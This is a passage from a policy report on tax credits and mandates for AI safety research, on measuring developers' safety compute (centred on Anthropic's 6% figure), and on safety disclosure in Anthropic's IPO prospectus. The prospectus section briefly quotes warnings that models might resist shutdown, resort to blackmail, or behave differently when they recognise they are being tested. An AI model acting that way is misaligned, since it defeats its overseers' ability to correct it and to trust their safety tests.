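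Congress could choose other bases. The table below compares four in year 2, when the company spends $120 million after spending $80 million, $90 million and $100 million in the previous three years.

| What the 25% applies to | Credit in year 2 | Present value of the credit on an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, if above last year's | $30.0 million | 25 cents |
| Spending above last year's | $5.0 million | 1.6 cents |
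| Spending above half the average of the last three years | $18.8 million | 14 cents |
| Spending above a fixed $90 million | $7.5 million | 25 cents |

The 25 cents in the first row assumes that the company will still pass the threshold next year. A fixed base looks best because it keeps the full incentive at a quarter of the cost, but it goes out of date, as the early-1980s base for the basic research payments credit did. The proposed credit would last ten years, in an industry whose budgets can double in one. A developer founded after the base years would also have no history to measure against.

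### Rewarding safety without taxing capability research

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Developers keep the profits from powerful systems, while everyone shares the risk of a disaster. The usual remedy, making developers bear that risk through regulation or liability, faces political resistance. The White House sees AI as a race with China and wants fewer rules, and lawmakers tend to regard any rule that binds only American companies as a handicap.

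They answer that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Suppose a capability project costs 10 and returns 12 to the company, while a safety project costs 10 and returns 8. A 25% tax on the cost of capability research would turn the first project's profit of 2 into a loss of 0.5, and the safety project would still lose 2, so the company would do neither. With a 25% credit for safety research instead, the safety project would make 0.5 and the capability project would still make 2, so the company would do both.

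This works if the company can hire more people and obtain more compute. If it has only enough chips for one project, it will still choose the capability project, because 2 is more than 0.5. The credit would have to exceed 40% to change that choice, and the capability project would then have to wait. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, seems to accept that some of this will happen. He expects a credit to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Even without a tax on capability research, the credit would slow it somewhat whenever compute was scarce. That weakens the claim that the policy has no downside in a race, though a company would make the trade only when it gained from it.

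The proposal changed before publication. The abstract of the 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, appeared in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* and listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism. The published abstract lists a research credit, incentives for consumers and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. In his review of the draft, Narotzki says the research credit would cover work such as alignment research, tests against malicious users, interpretability and training staff to design secure systems. The draft also considered faster deductions and direct subsidies.

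#### Credits for customers

Arbel calls the consumer incentive an "AI Reliability Credit" in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) and a "usage credit" in his 2026 essay. In the essay, he imagines a business that gets a 10% tax credit on every token, the small unit of text by which developers usually charge. A business that spends $1 million a year on a certified model would get $100,000 back. A competing developer without the certificate would have to charge 10% less to match the discount.

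The precedent for Arbel's proposal is the tax credit for energy-efficient appliances. He argues that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for such tax advantages, so an American credit could influence foreign AI developers beyond the reach of American regulators. But energy use is much easier to measure than safety. Arbel wants certificates to cover resistance to attack, interpretability and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. He concedes that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and revising them every six or twelve months.

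A usage credit would reward results instead of spending, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If every sale had qualified for a 10% credit, the credits for its customers alone would have cost $3.3 billion. The real figure would be lower because foreign customers would not qualify. The credit would also discourage publication, since a developer that shared the method behind its certificate would help its competitors earn one.

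#### Repayment after a failure

The recapture rule would make a developer return tax benefits if its system later caused a serious safety failure, and the money would pay for public safety research. A company that had claimed $25 million a year for four years would owe $100 million. Unlike an ordinary research credit, the rule would give the company a reason to care whether its research works.

If only the safety credit were at stake, a developer that had spent $400 million on safety research would have to repay its $100 million of credits after an accident, while one that had done no safety research would repay nothing after an identical accident. The tax surcharges in the 2025 draft would have avoided this disparity by applying to unsafe developers whether or not they had claimed a credit. Congress could also extend recapture to the ordinary research credit, which nearly every profitable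 developer claims. Either way, the money for public research would arrive mainly after accidents, so it could not support a steady programme.

### Earlier suggestions and the response in Congress

The idea of a tax credit for research with a public purpose predates both proposals. In a 2021 Belfer Center brief, Jake Taylor proposed a credit based on the number of research staff a company employs in fields chosen by government agencies. The company would earn it by working with an agency on a joint project, so officials would see the work as it happened. Taylor suggested trying the idea in the new federal AI programme. Because the credit is based on staff rather than equipment, it would do little for safety experiments whose main cost is compute.

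*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, considered letting companies deduct an extra 50% of safety researchers' salaries. At a 21% tax rate, that would be worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary. Its author thought the idea had more problems than benefits so far.

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios. Axios judged that financial incentives had a better chance than rules because Republicans had almost no interest in regulating AI. The package became law that summer. It restored the immediate deduction for all domestic research but contained no credit for safety research.

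Later bills proposed tax credits mainly for training workers. H.R. 7576, the AI Workforce Training Act, would give employers 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee, according to Quiver Quantitative. American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes a broad AI bill with a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity, and a draft from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) includes a credit for the same purpose. Neither kind of credit would pay for research into a developer's own models.

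Some senators would rather tax the industry. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund that AI companies would pay for, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants excise taxes on automation and smaller deductions for equipment.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain would, before 2029, enact a tax incentive for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Its background note found that no such legislation had advanced beyond a proposal. The political premise behind both credits may be weakening. In June 2026 a House Republican introduced a bill that would require developers to report serious safety incidents (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026).

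### Rich companies

The largest AI developers can afford any safety research they want, so a credit may simply add to their profits. For example, a company with a $500 million safety budget might exceed last year's level and receive a credit for 25% of all its safety spending. If its research responds to cost with an elasticity of 1, it does an extra $125 million of research and collects $156 million in credits. Four-fifths of the credits pay for research it would have done anyway. The credit also reduces the company's deduction, which brings the Treasury's net cost to about $123 million, or roughly one dollar for each dollar of new research. A 10% credit does slightly better, producing $1.15 of new research per dollar, because it pays less for the existing budget.

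Arbel replies that a lack of money was never the problem. He argues that drug companies were rich too, and the orphan drug credit still changed where they spent their next dollar. He cites the OpenAI safety team from the 2025 memo, which he says received 1% to 2% of the company's compute instead of the promised 20%. OpenAI had the compute and used it for other things. He adds that safety budgets are now so small that a modest subsidy could make a noticeable difference.

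As the reply says, a rich company can respond to a price, but this credit may be too small to change its decisions. If a cluster of chips costs $100 million and would earn the company $150 million in capability research but only $100 million in safety research, a $25 million credit does not change the decision. The credit may also fail to reach the research director who decides how to use the chips, because the tax department may collect the money while the research budget stays the same, unless the company charges safety projects at their after-tax cost. If Congress copied the existing research credit's rules on which costs qualify, chips that a company owns would not count, so the credit would not cover the computing power that OpenAI's team lacked.

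A credit for safety research that a company already funds frees up money for anything, including capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) modelled subsidies to competing developers. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. A windfall from a safety credit would broadly resemble such a subsidy.

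### Companies that owe no tax

A loss-making developer cannot use an ordinary credit straight away, so Haykel suggests in a footnote making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable. With a refundable credit, the government pays cash to a company that owes no tax. With a transferable one, the company can sell the credit to another company that does owe tax, usually for less than its face value.

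For a company that earns a $25 million credit on $100 million of safety research, the options are worth:

| Form of the credit | Present value |
|---|---|
| Refundable, paid at once | $25.0 million |
| Sold at 92 cents per dollar (an assumed price) | $23.0 million |
| Carried forward and used after 5 years | $18.0 million |
| Carried forward and used after 10 years | $12.9 million |

The Belfer Center brief proposes letting companies keep credits for later, use them as collateral for loans or pass them to a buyer of the business. It suggests limiting these options to small companies, such as those with fewer than 50 employees, which would exclude a large developer that loses billions.

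A refund would most help companies that are still unprofitable, as Anthropic once was. It would also attract the most false claims, because a company could collect cash without having any income. British experience suggests that tax officials would need to check claims before paying them. Selling credits gives the buyer a reason to check the claim, since the buyer may lose money if the IRS later rejects it, but part of the subsidy goes to the buyer.

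### Who decides what counts as safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation leaves the definitions to the Treasury and the IRS, with advice from other agencies. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, that companies will lobby for weak standards and that developers may move to countries with laxer rules. The risk of relocation comes mainly from the penalties, since a credit gives companies little reason to leave.

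Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research the most serious objection to a subsidy. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety. He answers that audits and outside attestation would check developers' claims. He also argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research would be irrational, particularly given the damage to their reputation if someone found out.

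The second answer overlooks an easier way to cheat, which is to relabel existing capability research as safety research without diverting any money. A developer that spends $5 billion on capability research could call 1% of it safety research and gain $12.5 million from a 25% credit. The threshold in the first proposal makes the temptation far greater. In year 3 of the earlier example, relabelling $1 million would earn the company $30.25 million. Its managers might not regard this as cheating, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably can serve both safety and capability.

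The 2025 draft relied more on administration. Arbel pointed out that the IRS already examines claims for the research credit, and suggested that companies supply detailed records of their safety work and the IRS use industry benchmarks as they emerge. According to Narotzki, the two professors also replied that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They would begin with broad categories of spending that an auditor could verify, and refine them later.

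Starting with a broad credit makes sense for salaries, because an auditor can check who worked on a red team, but less sense for training runs, where the same compute improves both safety and capability. Taylor's approach of having an agency take part in the project would produce better evidence than an audit years later, but it would need more staff and cover fewer projects. How developers separate safety work from capability work affects all of these designs, and Anthropic's measure of its safety compute is the most detailed attempt so far.

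### Publishing dangerous findings

In the first proposal, publication gives the public something in return for the subsidy and, Haykel notes, lets outsiders assess whether the credit is producing meaningful research. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a sequence of prompts that makes a model explain how to alter a virus, or a flaw that would let a thief copy a model's weights. The proposal therefore allows redactions, under standards that the Treasury and the IRS would set.

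Redaction makes it harder to check the research that most needs checking. If the company decides what to remove, it can call a commercially valuable method dangerous and keep it secret. If the government decides, someone with technical knowledge and permission to see sensitive material has to read the full results. One workable compromise would be for the company to publish its methods and a summary, and give the full report in confidence to a government testing institute, which could tell other developers about any flaw that affects them.

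The publication requirement makes the credit less attractive for findings that are safe to publish. Suppose a project costs 10 and returns 12 if the company keeps the results secret, but only 8 if it publishes them. The company earns 2 by keeping the results secret and 0.5 by publishing them with a credit of 2.5, so it keeps them secret and doesn't claim the credit for the project. The credit would go mostly to research that companies were already willing to publish.

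Arbel acknowledges that credits do not solve this problem and proposes patents with compulsory licences. Anyone could use a patented safety method for a modest royalty, so the inventor would earn something but could not stop competitors from using the method. In the earlier example of an alignment project that loses the company 4 and brings outsiders 24, royalties equal to a sixth of the outside benefit would cover the loss. Royalties would be hard to collect, because a company can rarely tell which methods a competitor used to train its model.

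### Grants instead of credits

The company chooses the research under a tax credit, while the agency chooses it under a grant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) applies the spillover argument to exploratory safety research, and notes that many experts doubt whether small refinements of today's safety methods will be enough for more capable systems. If they are right, the research that most needs support is exploratory work, which companies are least likely to choose themselves.

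The $123 million that a 25% credit would cost for the company with the $500 million budget could instead go to grants, less the cost of running them. At an elasticity of 1, the grants would fund about as much new research as the credit. At an elasticity of 1.3, the credit would produce more research than grants, about $1.24 per dollar. But grants can pay for work like the earlier alignment project, which a company would not fund even with a 25% credit. Credits have an advantage for work that requires access to unreleased models, which outside researchers seldom get.

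Congress also has a bill for grants, H.R. 6402, which would require the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to set up a grant programme for safe AI models and research. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the bill went to the House science committee on December 3, 2025, and lists no later action. The Academy would have to send Congress a plan, budget and timetable within a year, according to Congress.wiki, which names industry influence and duplication of existing programmes among the drawbacks.

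### Mandates instead of credits

A rule requiring a minimum amount of safety research would cost the Treasury little and would bind companies that ignore a tax credit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares this kind of rule with a credit in an economic model where one AI developer sells to several competing businesses. The businesses suffer when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer system. But because they bargain over the price, the developer keeps only part of the value its safety work creates and therefore invests too little.

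Tsoy's equations show by how much. If customers pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own, dividing the developer's actual investment by the level that would be best for the industry gives:

actual investment ÷ best investment = φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

Here φ is the developer's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its safety training carries over to customers' tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the developer invests a quarter of the best amount. A subsidy of 25% of its costs would raise this to 44%, and a subsidy of 50% would raise it to the best amount.

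A minimum standard could reach the same level without public money. But it would reduce the developer's profit and, if too strict, could drive the developer out of the market. Fines for accidents also raise investment and lower profits. Subsidies raise both but need funding, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of the cost through taxes on the companies that benefit. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to a chatbot that gives bad legal advice than to alignment research.

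Another kind of mandate would reserve compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Such a rule would directly address the lack of compute that OpenAI's safety team faced. But it would also delay better models for customers by taking compute from capability research. The rule would need the same definition of safety research as a tax credit, and a company could comply by relabelling training runs as safety research.

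Arbel does not see credits as a replacement for mandates. He argues that regulators do not yet know what to require, and that subsidised research could help them find out. Practices that developers adopt voluntarily could also become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, which would put pressure on developers that had not adopted them. He considers the downside small because credits are cheap and do not rule out other policies later.

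A credit on a company's entire safety budget is not especially cheap, as the $500 million example shows. His argument about timing is stronger, because a mandate for research that nobody can yet specify would mostly produce paperwork. Some safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, is already specific enough to require. Once the law required those tests, a credit for them would pay companies to obey it, so Congress would have to limit the credit to research beyond the legal minimum.

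## Anthropic's measure of how much computing goes to safety

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI carries out, and how closely it oversees its AI agents. The paper presents these figures as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development. Soni reported for Reuters that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and that the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

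Some press accounts misstate the 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the figures cover only research compute, and safety research includes much more than monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* matches Reuters' account.

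The two shares also limit how much of the research compute AI agents can have been using:

6% = a × 12% + (1 − a) × x

Here a is the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, and x is the share of the remaining research compute that went to safety. Since x can't be negative, a can't be much more than half. If a was a quarter, x was 4%. Large training runs may explain the gap between 12% and x, because they use a lot of compute, mainly serve capability research and don't need an agent to direct them.

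### How Anthropic counted

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates as July 13 to 20 and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted the compute used for it as capability work. Soni reports that the company calls its figures conservative for this reason.

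How mixed work is counted can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, 6 of every 100 units of research compute mainly serve safety, 20 serve safety and capability equally, and 74 mainly serve capability. Anthropic's method gives a safety share of 6%. Counting half of the mixed work as safety gives 16%, and counting all of it gives 26%.

But Anthropic's method seems to count a project entirely as safety research even if it helps safety only somewhat more than capability. A stricter method would give a lower figure, so 6% is conservative only compared with more generous ones.

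One week is also a small sample. If a safety programme uses the same amount of compute every week, its share falls from 6% to 3% when a new training run doubles the company's research compute. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should make such swings visible.

The 6% can't be applied to Anthropic's whole compute bill, because that includes the cost of serving customers. If all of the $18.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 had gone to research, 6% would be $1.1 billion. The real sum must be well below that.

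### Compute and salaries

Anthropic chose to track compute partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. It is a less complete measure of spending, since some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. A company's safety share of all research spending is:

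safety share of spending = c × s + (1 − c) × w

Here c is the share of the research budget spent on compute, s is the safety share of compute and w is the safety share of salaries. For example, a company might spend $800 million on research compute and $200 million on researchers' salaries. If safety work gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the salaries, it costs $48 million in compute and $40 million in salaries, or 8.8% of the total budget.

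The compute share would accurately measure safety spending if safety researchers also earned 6% of salaries. It probably understates this spending at most AI developers because, as Infobae notes, safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. The error is greatest for alignment theory. A company could double its team of theorists without visibly changing its compute figures, so it would also need to publish how its researchers divide their time.

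The measure will mean something different as AI agents take over research. When Claude does a task that a salaried safety researcher used to do, the cost moves from payroll to compute. The safety share of compute may then rise even if the company does no more safety research than before. The switch also affects the research credit, which covers wages but not chips that the company owns.

### What OpenAI promised and what it publishes

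In 2023, OpenAI promised its new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, not a share of each year's research compute, so if OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, the pledge would equal only 2% of the new total. OpenAI closed the team within a year. According to Arbel, the team had received only a small fraction of the promised compute. Outsiders had no regular figures for tracking the pledge.

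By 2026 OpenAI was publishing more, but not how much of its computing went to safety. Soni reports that the day before Anthropic released its figures, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and released the first six. In November it published data on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. thezvi welcomed the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but pointed out that perplexity captures only the first stage of training and that scores are hard to compare because developers divide up text differently. The data gives some indication of the pace of capability research, but can't be used to work out the safety budget.

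The same newsletter quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is better than compute alone for tracking progress. He argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. If a developer doubled its efficiency, it could halve the compute it uses for capabilities and make about the same progress, and the share of its compute going to safety would rise.

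Anthropic would like its competitors to publish similar figures. According to Business Today, it acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for calculating them. Without one, two companies doing identical research could report different figures, such as the 6% and 26% in the earlier example.

### Where to draw the line

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to supply a standard definition. They want to use laws or voluntary commitments to slow AI development by restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They argue that a workable definition must be simple enough that reasonable experts would usually agree on how to apply it. Cutting the compute it covers must also slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redesign or redescribe their work to escape the definition.

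Westover and Sheffield's scheme doesn't count what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" as capability work. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and they want outsiders to keep access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, and the scheme could drop one or both exemptions if auditors found them too hard to apply.

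In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability work than too little. A company that passes off capability research as safety research keeps speeding up AI development and defeats the restriction, whereas a company loses only some of its allowance if an auditor wrongly counts a safety project as capability research. But the safety team must then compete with product teams for restricted compute, and may not get it. This is a particular risk for interpretability research, which can serve both safety and capabilities.

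Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but a tax credit also pays for salaries. Alignment theory would therefore be one of the main things to define for a credit, though it would hardly matter under their scheme.

Dean and Larsen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In their example of a company's disclosure, 64% of all compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research. The 4% is about 6% of the two combined, which is close to Anthropic's figure, although Anthropic's share would probably be lower under this stricter test.

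### Three borderline projects

Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, because a model that ignores its operator's limits is dangerous, but it also makes the model more useful to paying customers. Under Dean and Larsen's test, this training is capability work. Anthropic's method might count a project as safety work if it aimed mainly at making a model respect safety limits. Ordinary training in following instructions would at best be a tie between safety and capability, which the method would also count as capability work.

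Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are easier to classify when they come after training. Testing whether a finished model can help someone build a biological weapon is safety work if the team uses the result only to decide on safeguards. It becomes capability work if engineers train the next model on the same test problems or use the scores to choose a better training method. The company might run the same tests in both cases, so an auditor would have to check how it used the results.

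Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or other models check it for signs of trouble. Experiments on keeping that reasoning readable look like narrow safety work, particularly if they make the model slightly worse at its tasks. But if a company adds a readability requirement to a $100 million training run for its next commercial model, the run's compute should count as capability compute under either scheme, because the run still produces a more capable model. At most, the company could claim the extra cost of the requirement, perhaps $2 million, and that claim would become doubtful if clearer reasoning also led to better answers.

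### Why companies would overcount safety

In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The company in their example would have to move about half of all its compute to other uses, though it could avoid some of that by relabelling capability research as safety research.

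A tax credit rewards the same relabelling. In the earlier example, a cluster of chips that cost $100 million would earn a company $150 million in capability research and $100 million in safety research. Suppose the company uses the cluster for capability research but reports it as safety research. The table shows how much more it would earn than from the best honest use of the cluster:

| Policy | Company's gain from the false label |
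|---|---|
| 25% credit for safety spending | $25 million |
| Cap that the company has already reached | $50 million |
| Both policies | $50 million |

Adding the credit to the cap doesn't increase the gain, because the company would also earn the credit by using the cluster for real safety research. The cap creates the stronger temptation here, but only for companies that have reached it, while a credit on all safety spending tempts every company that can use it. Under either policy, an auditor should be suspicious of a high safety figure. The rule of counting doubtful cases as capability work would protect both the cap and the Treasury, but under a credit it would also deny support to some useful research with mixed effects.

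Anthropic's figures came before any such credit or cap, so it had less reason to inflate them. It may still have wanted a high number, because it presents itself to customers and job candidates as a careful developer. But it counted ties as capability work, which lowered the figure and makes the 6% more believable. The company might choose differently if each percentage point were worth millions of dollars.

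Another problem with a cap agreed between developers is that American antitrust law could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. A tax credit needs no agreement, since each company can decide for itself whether to claim it.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

A company's summary percentages are not enough to audit its classification. Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a log of every computing job, measured in hours of chip use. For a research job, the log would show:

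- who was responsible for it
- which chips it used, and when
- the code and data
- any agent that started it, and any further jobs or agents that it started

With such a log, an auditor could discover that a "safety" evaluation supplied training data for a commercial model. The company would convert the different chips to a common unit, classify the jobs using both AI and people, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe some projects that it had classed as non-capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to come up. Dean and Larsen suggest 30. If a fraction f of the supposed non-capability compute carries the wrong label, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is roughly:

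1 − (1 − f)³⁰

The chance is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. The auditor must also recognise the false label, which requires understanding the research and being able to question the people doing it.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes between checking the reported compute and making sure the company has no hidden compute. An accurate log of one data centre is little use if the company does its capability research in another. The company could also rent outside computers or use another developer's model. To check compliance with a cap, an auditor therefore needs a full inventory of the company's chips and a way to look for outside computing.

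An auditor of a tax credit has less reason to look for hidden capability research, because hiding it earns the company nothing. The more likely abuses are charging idle chips to the safety team, claiming for the same computing twice or listing product engineers as safety researchers. To check for these, the auditor has to compare the log with cloud invoices, payroll and records of how staff spend their time.

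Even a good audit may be too imprecise for a tax credit. Dean and Larsen concede that determined companies could evade their basic method, but think that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would hardly matter when checking a cut in capability research from 64% to 15%. But it is larger than the entire 4% that goes to other research in their example, which is the part a credit would subsidise.

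Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or other reports that carry real liability for false statements. They expect that chief executives and boards facing such liability would check the numbers more carefully themselves.

Besides publishing percentages, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measurements such as the compute shares, verify safety practices and report incidents. If their access includes job logs and the reasons for each classification, they could check the 6% figure themselves.

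## What Anthropic's prospectus says about safety spending

Anthropic published its compute figures voluntarily. When it decided to sell shares to the public, federal law required it to disclose much more. The company sent a first confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, on June 1, 2026. Reporters saw a later draft in September. Anthropic made the registration statement public on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10.

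The September draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Press accounts of the public version and its amendments describe losses, customers and contracts in detail but don't mention a figure for safety research, so these versions probably omit it too.

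Anthropic gives precise figures for many other costs. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). By November 10 it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). It also mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects (Hindustan Times, 2026).

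Some of these figures took months to appear. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. Anthropic filled it in on November 2. SEC staff can ask a company for more information during a review, but companies also make changes for their own reasons. The SEC normally publishes its letters some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders may learn whether its staff asked about safety costs.

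### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in the public version of its prospectus to risk factors, the section on what could go wrong for investors. There, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). thezvi still thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company.

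Several warnings concern the limits of safety testing. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, and the company might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Better tests could therefore save Anthropic money. But the company also warns that AI-assisted research could produce new models faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

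Anthropic says that insuring against a catastrophe may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry. An uninsured accident could cost the company its whole value, about $1.02 trillion at the top of its November price range, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent one.

An accident at another developer could also hurt Anthropic by causing a public backlash and strict regulation of the whole industry. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to publish safety methods that its competitors can use. Every other developer would also benefit from avoiding a backlash, which weakens that reason.

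Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds among compute, expensive staff and safety. It also says the returns on safety investment are unclear. In the amended prospectus, it warns that it may fail to train competitive models or serve its customers if it can't get enough compute or allocates it poorly among its workloads (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026)).

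A safety team at Anthropic probably competes with other teams for chips more than for money, as OpenAI's did, because compute seems scarcer than cash for now. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and expected to raise another $84.6 billion after fees at the middle of its price range. It has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs much more than compute it books years ahead.

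Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). On November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently" reach a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Reaching it would trigger further safety requirements, which would probably raise the company's costs.

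Anthropic also argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* explains. A company that believes this could count much of its capability research as safety spending, so a figure for safety spending would need a definition of what it includes.

### What investors have a right to know

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. These include harm to the public if it could also harm the business, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus.

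The company must also discuss its results and any known trends reasonably likely to affect them materially. This is why investors can read about Anthropic's donation-matching programme, which produced $2.0 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter and helped turn an operating profit into a loss. Safety research that grows steadily with the rest of the business is less likely to need a separate explanation.

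Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be. If an accident had a 1% chance of wiping out a company worth $1.02 trillion, the expected loss would be $10.2 billion, which investors would want to know about.

The cost of preventing the accident may not look material. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spent at most $1.1 billion on safety compute in the first nine months of 2026, or about 3% of its operating expenses. SEC staff warn companies against relying on percentages alone, and an investor could argue that the safety budget matters more at a company that presents itself as careful. But Anthropic can reasonably argue that the risk of an accident is material while its safety budget is not.

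American accounting standards require companies to disclose their total research expense, but not to divide it between safety and capability. A separate standard requires a company to disclose significant expenses that its chief decision-maker regularly receives as part of a business segment's profit figures. If Anthropic's chief executive received a large safety total in this form, the company might have to publish it. The rule could perversely discourage companies from preparing such a total.

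A new standard will require companies to show how much of each main expense line went to employee compensation, depreciation and a few other categories, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Anthropic's first full-year figures under this standard would cover 2027. They would separate researchers' pay from other costs, but rented compute would be grouped with the remaining costs, which the company describes in words.

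Together with a published compute share, these figures would at least put bounds on the safety budget. In the earlier example, compute took 80% of the research budget and safety got 6% of that compute, so safety's share of the whole budget must lie between 4.8%, if no researcher works on safety, and 24.8%, if they all do.

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure. Companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects it has on their own operations and consumer products. The recommendation does not bind the SEC, and it does not include disclosure of safety spending.

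### SpaceX and Alphabet

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 main pages of its prospectus, or 14%, compared with 28% in Anthropic's public filing. Those 38 pages also had to cover the risks of rockets and satellites. Wang and Soni found that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

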